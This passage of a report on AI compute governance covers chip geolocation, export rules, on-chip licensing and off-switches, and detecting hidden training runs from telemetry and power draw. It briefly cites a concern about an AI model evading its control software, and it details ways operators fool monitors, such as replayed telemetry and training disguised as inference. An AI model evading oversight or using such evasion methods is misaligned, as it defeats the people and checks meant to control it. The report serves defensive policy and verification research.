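| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | The chip could be in Johor or Shanghai |

The last row shows the method's main limit, which is that it can prove a chip is near a landmark but cannot prove it is far away. A chip in Shanghai cannot reply to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, but a chip in Johor can easily take 40 if the network is busy or its owner adds a delay, so a slow reply does not prove smuggling. The verifier can show that a chip is outside China only by showing that it is close to somewhere else, so landmarks are needed near every place where chips are supposed to be.

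A chip that has reached a Chinese buyer will most likely never respond to a location check, but a chip that is in a warehouse, switched off or broken will not respond either. IAPS notes that the method provides little information about chips in shipping and storage. Officials therefore also need a register of the chips that should be responding, so that after a long silence somebody can ask the owner for an explanation or send an inspector.

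The result also depends on the chip's private key staying secret, which Scher and Thiergart call the main security issue. If a smuggler extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Johor can sign the challenges promptly while the chip runs in Shanghai, and the landmark won't detect the deception. Forwarding the challenges from Johor to Shanghai doesn't help the smuggler, because the round trip takes too long. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before the method could withstand a hostile state. A smuggling ring is a weaker opponent, and if every chip has its own key, the ring would have to extract one from each chip it wanted to hide.

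Satellite positioning is far more precise, but GPS signals don't get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake. The extra precision is not very important, since the usual question is which country a chip is in.

Delay-based checks look cheap compared with the chips. Transformer reports IAPS estimates that updating the firmware, the basic software built into a device, would cost under $1 million, and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total, per year. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers rented from Google, so a verifier might not need to build its own.

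CSET published the most thorough comparison in September 2026. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed whether inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based geolocation checks met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each of these two methods would detect for its cost. Inspections never detected more chips per dollar than delay-based checks, Feldgoise tells Tavenner. The result depends on how the simulations modelled smugglers, and Feldgoise says that delay-based checks have serious limitations of their own. CSET recommends using both methods, with inspectors following up on leads from the delay-based checks.

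Such leads come too late to recover the chips, which by then may be in a country where American law doesn't apply. But if a buyer's chips stop responding a week after delivery, the seller can withhold the next shipment, and BIS can look into others who dealt with that buyer. Some smugglers may also decide that the extra trouble isn't worth it, though Feldgoise thinks the size of this deterrent effect can't be known.

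### Nvidia's own tracking tool

Nvidia already has a product that does some of this tracing. Customers install the software, called Fleet Intelligence, on their servers. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. It reads data about the chips and sends the data to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An early version estimated location by measuring communication delays with Nvidia's servers, an Nvidia official told reporters, according to TRT World.

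Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of chips: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation, in which the chip cryptographically signs statements about its identity and configuration. On Hopper chips, which include the H100, it doesn't use attestation and so relies more on what the customer's server reports.

For most of 2026, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used it. Nvidia then began requiring it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to be official partners, Tom's Hardware reported. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States would also have to use the tool, so that they could show their chips' identity and location in Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to visit customers'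 sites after delivery. At that time, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

That is less than a quarter of the number of chips that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. The number is also weak evidence of how much smuggling the tool would catch, because the customers who installed it while it was voluntary were presumably not the ones diverting chips. Nvidia gave no deadline for the new requirement and did not explain how audits would verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia also disclosed no penalty for providers that fail to comply. An obvious penalty would be refusing to sell them more chips, which would be severe for a cloud company that depends on Nvidia.

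The announcement shows that a chip maker can impose location checks through its sales contracts without a new law. But the company can drop such a policy at any time, which is one argument for legislation.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has diverted them. The options include on-site audits, company certifications and delay-based checks, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require. Companies would also have to tell the government if they suspected that their chips had reached prohibited users (The Standard).

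The original House bill gave Commerce six months to write the rules. The March 2026 committee version allows up to a year after enactment, and requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible at the time. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031 (CBO (2026)). Chip makers and their customers would pay for the checks.

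By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last key lawmaker to approve including it, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, in the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the final package. If the one-year limit survived, the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027.

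Whether chip makers can comply is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical talks that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Infobae reports that Nvidia did not comment on Foster's account. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

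Nvidia's own product makes it hard to argue that checking chips' location is infeasible, at least for its newer chips, but it is fair to call it untested. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the bill, argues that geolocation can be brittle and that nobody has tried it at this scale. Google already tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, but it has no reason to hide their location from itself. A trial with customers who try to cheat would be much more informative. As worded, the bill would let the Commerce Department run one before choosing a method.

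The other main objection is about trust. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, hidden ways into a customer's system, and Nvidia denies that its chips have any. Replying to a challenge doesn't require the ability to read a customer's data or interfere with its work. Supporters also stress that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area (Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*). Still, foreign buyers would have to accept some of this without proof, and Transformer notes a concern that a tracking mandate could drive them towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In late 2025 Huawei's chips were well behind in quality and quantity, so the threat may have been modest then, but it will grow as Chinese chips improve.

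The bill excludes kill switches, so officials who find a chip in the wrong country could not turn it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to run.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the data centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. A location check would confirm that these chips are where they should be, but it would not show who is using them or what they are computing.

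To learn who uses the chips, a government needs cloud companies to identify their customers, much as banks must. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a step towards this. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers subsidiaries of companies based there and access through a middleman.

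Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 36,000 units. The limit therefore allows about 333 of these chips:

12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333

Running at 40 per cent of top speed, 333 B200s would take slightly more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. So the rule allows a fair amount of research and commercial use but makes large training runs at a single data centre impractical. Data centres that share workloads count as one, but a customer could still stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected companies.

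BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether companies from the listed countries own or control them directly or indirectly. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the matter before going ahead. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, since an operator needs permission to begin renting them to a restricted customer. Like sworn statements, these checks are vulnerable to shell companies, which can rent chips as easily as they can buy them.

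The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to MeriTalk, companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Commerce will therefore get a licence application or a report for many of the chips that enter these five countries, a step towards the register it lacked in the Megaspeed case.

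The legal basis is weaker than the engineering. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, since nothing was shipped to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company that challenged the rule in court could cite BIS's earlier advice.

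The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this doubt by giving Commerce explicit power over remote access, and Nvidia says it supports legislation to do so. The act was still a bill in early December 2026, and was not one of the three that lawmakers had cleared for the defence package. One of those three, the AI Overwatch Act, contained provisions on overseas data centres that the White House had added, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

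In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue showed that a model's published weights can reveal which type of chip generated their random starting values, because different chips produce different patterns and traces of these can survive training. Depue found the pattern of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, and the method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed it (Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*). The method works only if a company publishes the weights, and it cannot show where the chips were, whether in Shanghai or in a rented hall in Johor, Malaysia.

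## Building measurement and limits into the chips

Location checks show where a chip is, and customer checks show who rents it, but neither shows how much computing it has done. A control built into the chip could count the operations the chip performs and compare the count with an allowance that an authority has signed. When the allowance ran out, the control would send a report, slow the chip down or stop it. Researchers call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms.

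A mechanism that only counts and reports a chip's operations would let a regulator independently check the compute that developers declare. If it could also stop the chip, it would work even on owners whom no court can reach. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want caps on chips' operations as part of a "pause button" that would halt training runs above an agreed threshold anywhere in the world. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) more cautiously presents chip licensing as an option if AI's risks come to warrant it, or for less trusted buyers.

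Unlike an off-switch in a chip, a legal order to switch off a model works only if the developer obeys it. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to throttle or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day.

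Software alone could in theory do some of the measuring. For example, a zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a training run without revealing anything else. But such methods still require far too much computation to use for AI, according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, and checks with no basis in hardware are easy to undermine.

### One licence from issue to expiry

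*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives what Ansari considers the most detailed design for an off-switch. The chip stops unless it regularly receives permission to keep running, just as a train with a dead man's switch stops if the driver lets go. A chip that ran until it was ordered to stop would be much less useful, because its owner could block the order by keeping the chip offline.

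A licence goes through these steps:

1. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero.
2. A small circuit in the chip generates a new random number, 128 bits long, and the owner passes it to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The circuit checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the chip. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds a set amount to the allowance.
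5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing some small but essential job, such as routing data. The chip is then useless until a new licence arrives.

The random number ensures that an owner can use each licence only once. Suppose a million chips each have 10,000 of these circuits, and every circuit uses two licences a day for five years. The circuits would together use about 3.7 × 10^13 random numbers out of a possible 3.4 × 10^38, so the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 10^-25.

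None of this requires a permanent internet connection, since the owner can carry the numbers and licences on a storage device. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a data centre doesn't stop whenever it loses contact with the authority.

Choosing the size of the allowance takes some thought, because a chip running below top speed uses it up more slowly. Suppose the authority wants to let one of Nvidia's B200 chips run for a week at its top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the allowance is about 1.4 × 10^21 operations. If the chip runs at 40 per cent of top speed, the licence lasts 17.5 days. An owner could also leave the chip switched on but idle and save the allowance for later.

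An expiry date solves this problem, though the chip then needs a reliable clock. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes licences with both a budget and an expiry date. The licensing authority makes each decision slowly, and the chip enforces it quickly and offline. The paper notes that hardware cannot determine whether a model has done harm, so people or institutions have to judge that before they renew a licence.

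A harder problem is that each allowance applies to one chip, while the legal threshold applies to the total compute of a training run. A regulator could try to limit a cluster of 10,000 chips to 10^25 FLOP by allowing each chip 10^21. But a developer with another 10,000 licensed chips could add them to the run and reach 2 × 10^25 without breaching any licence. To limit training runs, the mechanism has to track which chips are working together.

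### Three designs

Petrie would put thousands of the licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, in every chip. Each block controls a different piece of the chip. Attackers of computer systems usually have to succeed only once, but here they would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates of roughly four transistors each, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

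10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for the protections that makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found necessary. But even if each block needed three times as many, the blocks would take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip. The design work is probably a bigger burden. The blocks complicate the chip's layout, a fault in them could interrupt legitimate work, and only the chip's designer can add them. Data centres that keep their chips off outside networks for security would also have to let the random numbers out. These come to only 160 kilobytes per request for 10,000 blocks, but Petrie expects some operators to worry that other data might leave with them.

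Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would concentrate control in a small second processor, the guarantee processor, placed between the AI chip and the outside world. Both would sit in a sealed enclosure that detects tampering. The guarantee processor could read the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, and sign statements about them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, developed the idea for ARIA, a British government research funder, from a concept by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple.

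*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how this design can total the operations in a training run across many chips. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of the chips whose work has contributed to its data, with a count of operations for each. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it also sends the list, and the recipient merges it with its own.

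A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. A list with a separate entry for each chip counts A's 2,000 operations only once. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data such chips already exchange.

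The count could still miss work if a developer took the results of one run out of the system and brought them back as ordinary data for another. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors confirm the source of large incoming data transfers, or that the system impose a delay on unexplained data. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs and more than two years of waiting to reach 10^27.

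When training ends, the guarantee processors can certify that it took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing anything else about the model. The same hardware could enforce rules, and an authority could update those rules as AI changes.

FlexHEG is much more ambitious than the security blocks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version. Encrypting traffic between neighbouring chips would take about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power, and encrypting traffic to its memory about 11 per cent. The enclosure must release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and technicians can't simply open it for repairs. Ansari adds that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

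The cheapest option is to use circuits that chips already have. The H100 has performance counters that record operations, memory use, traffic between chips and power consumption. Nvidia designed them for finding faults in programs. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation proposal to use these counters for oversight, with added logic that sets a maximum according to a licence. In RAND's licensing scheme, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its performance. Intel sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which controls access to features already built into a processor.

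Firmware could also add licensing to existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier paper by Petrie, estimates that this might take less than a year for chips with certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. But nobody designed these chips to resist tampering by their owners. Ansari therefore thinks the counters suit domestic regulation of cooperative companies, and that enclosed guarantee processors are better for international agreements.

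| Design | Main cost | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | About 0.5% of the chip's transistors, plus design work | An attacker has to defeat thousands of blocks in every chip | Works only in new chips and limits each one separately |
| FlexHEG | $10 million to $100 million for development, plus some computing power for encryption | Can total a whole training run and keep its details private | Depends on one processor and one enclosure, and complicates cooling and repairs |
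| Existing counters and firmware | Mostly new firmware | Could work on chips already in use | Offers little protection against an owner who tampers |

A mechanism can slow a chip without stopping it completely. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models and restricted the models' use of the chip's fast internal memory. Cutting one of the memory resources to an eighth slowed the work by up to 80 per cent. The extra circuitry was negligible, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. Different restrictions affected different stages of the work. For instance, delaying the response from one memory greatly slowed writing an answer but hardly affected reading the prompt.

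Ma and Forzani worry more about an AI model that evades the software meant to control it than about smugglers. An operator with only vague suspicions could slow such a model down and investigate, whereas a complete shutdown would interrupt everyone's work. The paper leaves open how anyone would detect the misbehaviour, and its results come from a simulator, so they still need testing on a real chip.

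### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's paper on hardware lists 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. (These are separate from Ansari's 20 controls on deployed models.) The paper rates each mechanism on a four-level scale, and some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready but a stronger one is not.

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
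|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registers, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, FlexHEG, off-switches, proof of training |
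| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Large training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

The mechanisms an international treaty would need most are generally the least mature. A domestic regulator can do a lot with billing records, identity checks and the power to have a cloud company suspend a customer. Rival governments, however, may have no cloud company or inspector that they would all trust to look closely at their AI programmes. This is why Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect FlexHEG to be most distinctively useful in international governance.

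Physical inspections are one exception to the pattern, because they suit a treaty well and are possible now. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead in secret. Still, Ansari's advice that governments should pay for research on the immature mechanisms, instead of passing laws that assume they exist, seems sound.

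In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet fabricated Petrie's security blocks or FlexHEG, or tested either against physical attack. Some of the parts were further along:

- Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail.
- Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, unveiled in January 2026, encrypts all the links among its 72 GPUs, according to TechVerda's *Nvidia's Rubin*. Earlier Nvidia systems could protect work on only one GPU at a time. The largest training runs use thousands, so this is still only part of what oversight would need.
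- Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identified individual GPUs by small physical differences in the hardware, so that the check doesn't depend on a stored key. They achieved up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests.
- A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures that protect AI chips from physical tampering, according to a job notice by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. A job notice is thin evidence of how well they work.

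### How much protection is enough

The protection a mechanism needs depends on who wants to defeat it. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary.

A company that wants to avoid fees or paperwork will mostly look for weaknesses in the software and firmware. Current techniques can deal with these in principle, and the security only has to make tampering more expensive than complying. A large company would also struggle to hide a big tampering project from its own staff, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne think fairly modest security may suffice for domestic regulation.

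A well-funded criminal group can attack the hardware itself, though probably not on an industrial scale. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly against this kind of opponent, a secret project with a $1 billion budget that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips.

Even the best commercial enclosures would probably not stop a state with specialised laboratories from defeating any single chip. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under the American security standard for such equipment. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could. Defeating thousands of chips would take thousands of separate efforts, which Ansari considers economically implausible even for a state. The more serious danger is that a state secretly alters the design or the manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

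Tamper-evidence is a more realistic standard against states than keeping them out. It requires only that an attack leave a trace that an inspector can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras on the same principle to monitor nuclear material. Even a small chance of detection per chip adds up across many chips. If inspectors had only a one in 1,000 chance of noticing tampering on any particular chip, a state that tampered with 10,000 chips would have about a one in 22,000 chance of escaping notice (0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045). This calculation assumes that inspectors can get to the chips and that the chance of detection is independent for each chip, so it doesn't apply to a flaw hidden in the chips' shared design.

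Whether tamper-evidence is enough also depends on what the mechanism is for. It suits a mechanism that records past work, because a state that wants to appear compliant has to avoid leaving signs of tampering. It does much less for an off-switch, since a state that has decided to break an agreement openly won't mind if inspectors find out. Petrie and Aarne conclude that for promises about future use, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip when it detects tampering. That is harder to build, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

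### Objections

Any circuit that can stop a chip is a target for attack. A thief with the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop for good. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several people to use the key together, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

Buyers may also suspect that the mechanism hides a back door for spying. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and let outsiders take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. They would also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. These safeguards address the suspicion well for a small separate processor, but less well for blocks spread through a chip whose design is a trade secret. A licensing scheme that works as intended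 would also still let an outsider stop the owner's chips.

It therefore matters a great deal who that outsider is. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* points out that whoever holds the signing key is in effect the governing authority. A government with sole control of the key could shut down a political opponent's data centre, or much of another country's AI industry, just by not renewing licences.

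Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing this power among several governments, but the effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose five governments hold keys. If a licence needs four signatures, any two governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, all five have to refuse, which protects owners well but also lets a single government friendly to a dangerous project keep it going. For rule changes, a high threshold protects owners, because any new restriction needs broad agreement. A sensible scheme might therefore use different thresholds for renewing licences and for changing rules.

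Another safeguard is a set of uses, such as work on small clusters, that no authority can ever block. These permanent rules are difficult to get right, because the control achieves little if they allow too much, and nobody can fix a mistake in them on chips whose owners don't cooperate. The simplest safeguard is to leave out the off-switch. Petrie and colleagues argue that hardware that only verifies claims gives states no new coercive power. A domestic regulator can already fine companies, so verification-only hardware seems the better place for it to start.

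The privacy objection is weaker against counting operations than against most forms of monitoring, because the count reveals little about the work. But authorities may soon want more than a count, because people can use the same computation to find software flaws and either repair or exploit them, and a chip cannot detect which they intend. Under Dalrymple's original idea, authorities would not even need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably infeasible, partly because early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations.

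Foreign customers may prefer chips that nobody else can switch off, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving the producing countries that power. Petrie's firmware paper counters that licensing might allow sales that export rules now forbid. Nvidia has little to lose in China, where its data-centre revenue is close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But a licence offers nothing to customers in countries that can already buy the chips freely.

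Domestic developers also have alternatives to Nvidia. A JPMorgan report puts Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39 per cent, down from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025, as these developers turn to their own chips and to rival suppliers (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*). A rule that covered only Nvidia would miss much of the computing that leading developers use. An effective rule would have to apply to every designer of AI chips, perhaps through the few factories that make them.

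Even if new chips had built-in controls, older chips without them would remain in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects much of the world's computing power to be outside any hardware scheme for a substantial transition period, though the share would shrink as new chips replaced old ones. Equipment fitted around existing chips might help in the meantime. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts, if guards and inspectors made sure it was installed correctly.

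A country that can make its own chips could also leave an agreement by producing new ones without controls. Petrie and colleagues examined this risk with a simple game-theory model. In the model, the agreement holds if a country that breaks it has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the resulting race, if uncoordinated AI development carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power. These figures fit a break-even calculation in which staying in the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing:

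0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1

The 75 per cent depends on how quickly other countries would notice, and better verification can help them notice sooner. The other two numbers depend on what governments believe. Even with better verification, a government that thought AI was safe, or that victory was worth almost any risk, would have a reason to leave.

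## Checking what a data centre has computed

From outside, a data centre training a frontier model looks the same as one answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. An inspector walking among the racks learns little more, because all three jobs can run on the same chips. Once a job has ended and the operator has cleared the memory, the hardware shows no visible trace of it. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips would help, but they still need years of development.

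Overseers depend on indirect signs, such as power use, and on records from the operator. Claims that something did not happen are the hardest to check. A developer can show that it trained a certain model by producing the model, but to show that it trained no other large model, it has to account for what all its chips were doing the whole time.

### Billing records and workload classifiers

A regulator can already check a declared chip count and running time against the billing records of cloud companies, which are the easiest evidence to obtain. According to Ansari, cloud companies also record the type of chip and the network connections. A customer who rents 10,000 closely linked chips for two months is probably training a model, but the records don't show what the customer ran.

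Workload classification tries to sort jobs into types by their outward characteristics, without looking at the customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes first separating AI from other work that uses the same chips, such as scientific simulation, and then separating the stages of a model's life, such as training and deployment. The simplest classifier uses only the number and type of chips a customer has. Better ones also use power consumption, network traffic, and how busy the processors and memory are.

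Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. They were trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains logs from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The cluster's users had no reason to disguise their work.

Even when users are honest, a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 jobs, of which ten are large training runs, and the classifier misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so roughly five in six alarms will be false. A regulator who has to investigate each alarm needs to know what share of them will be false, as well as the classifier's accuracy.

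In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier on training that operators try to hide, using telemetry, the readings a chip reports about its own power, temperature and activity. Of the 93 training jobs in their data, 59 were disguised as inference or as work unrelated to AI. The classifier was about 98 per cent accurate overall but caught only 43 per cent of the hardest cases. In these, the operator used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small number of weights, and ran the brief updates in among ordinary inference. A more basic problem is that the operator's own software reads the telemetry. An operator could replay readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one, and no improvement to the classifier would reveal it.

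### Measuring power from outside the chip

A verifier can avoid that problem by measuring power with its own equipment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training is a short dip in power when the chip updates the weights.

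Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and for three of the four it caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training. The exception was again diluted LoRA, where it caught 48 to 88 per cent. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised that to at least 98 per cent.

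These classifiers need examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the current while an H200 chip did only the work its operator had declared, then monitored it for departures from that pattern. The method caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference tasks, typically within three seconds. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the five-second windows in which the chip was handling user requests and 0.1 per cent of those in which it was idle. An alarm required several flagged windows close together, so there was only one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

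If the same rate applied, a data centre with 10,000 chips and one probe per chip would still have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should disturb many chips at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip with a small model.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 windows of permitted work. Adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) made the monitor miss all of the best-hidden training without raising extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no warning. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with known training that resembles what a cheat would try.

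A single power meter on the whole building is more practical for an operator than probes on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from such a meter's readings. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between heavy computing and lighter communication, about once a second, so the building's power draw pulses. The researchers' software tracks this pulse even as its speed drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

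A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also combined the periods into a stricter test, which wrongly flagged about one innocent day in 1,000. The best disguise they found against this test was to vary the amount of work done between one weight update and the next. Of the runs that used it, 13 per cent went unnoticed for a whole day. In small experiments, using it took 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

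An operator could evade the meter by placing a battery between it and the chips to smooth out the pulses, though the verifier could respond by putting another meter on the chips' side of the battery. Harmless work can also set off an alarm if it is regular enough, as large batches of inference sometimes are. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The two studies by Kimpson and colleagues have since supplied some figures, but these come from one chip and from simulations. Nobody has published a rate measured at a working data centre.

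Power use is a poor guide to how much computing a data centre has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy an Nvidia A100 used per operation varied by a factor of two depending on the data and its place in memory, even within a single number format. An operator can therefore run the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for something else. In one test, two runs used the same total energy, but one contained hidden operations equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. The calculated worst case was 116 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

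Kimpson and colleagues could get the worst case down to 5.9 per cent, but only if the verifier re-ran the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed (which no deployable method can yet confirm) and could assume that the hidden work resembled AI computations they had measured. Even this is a lot of computing for a big cluster. If the same share applied to 10,000 B200 chips, the time they would need to perform 10^25 hidden operations, the number in the EU's threshold, would be:

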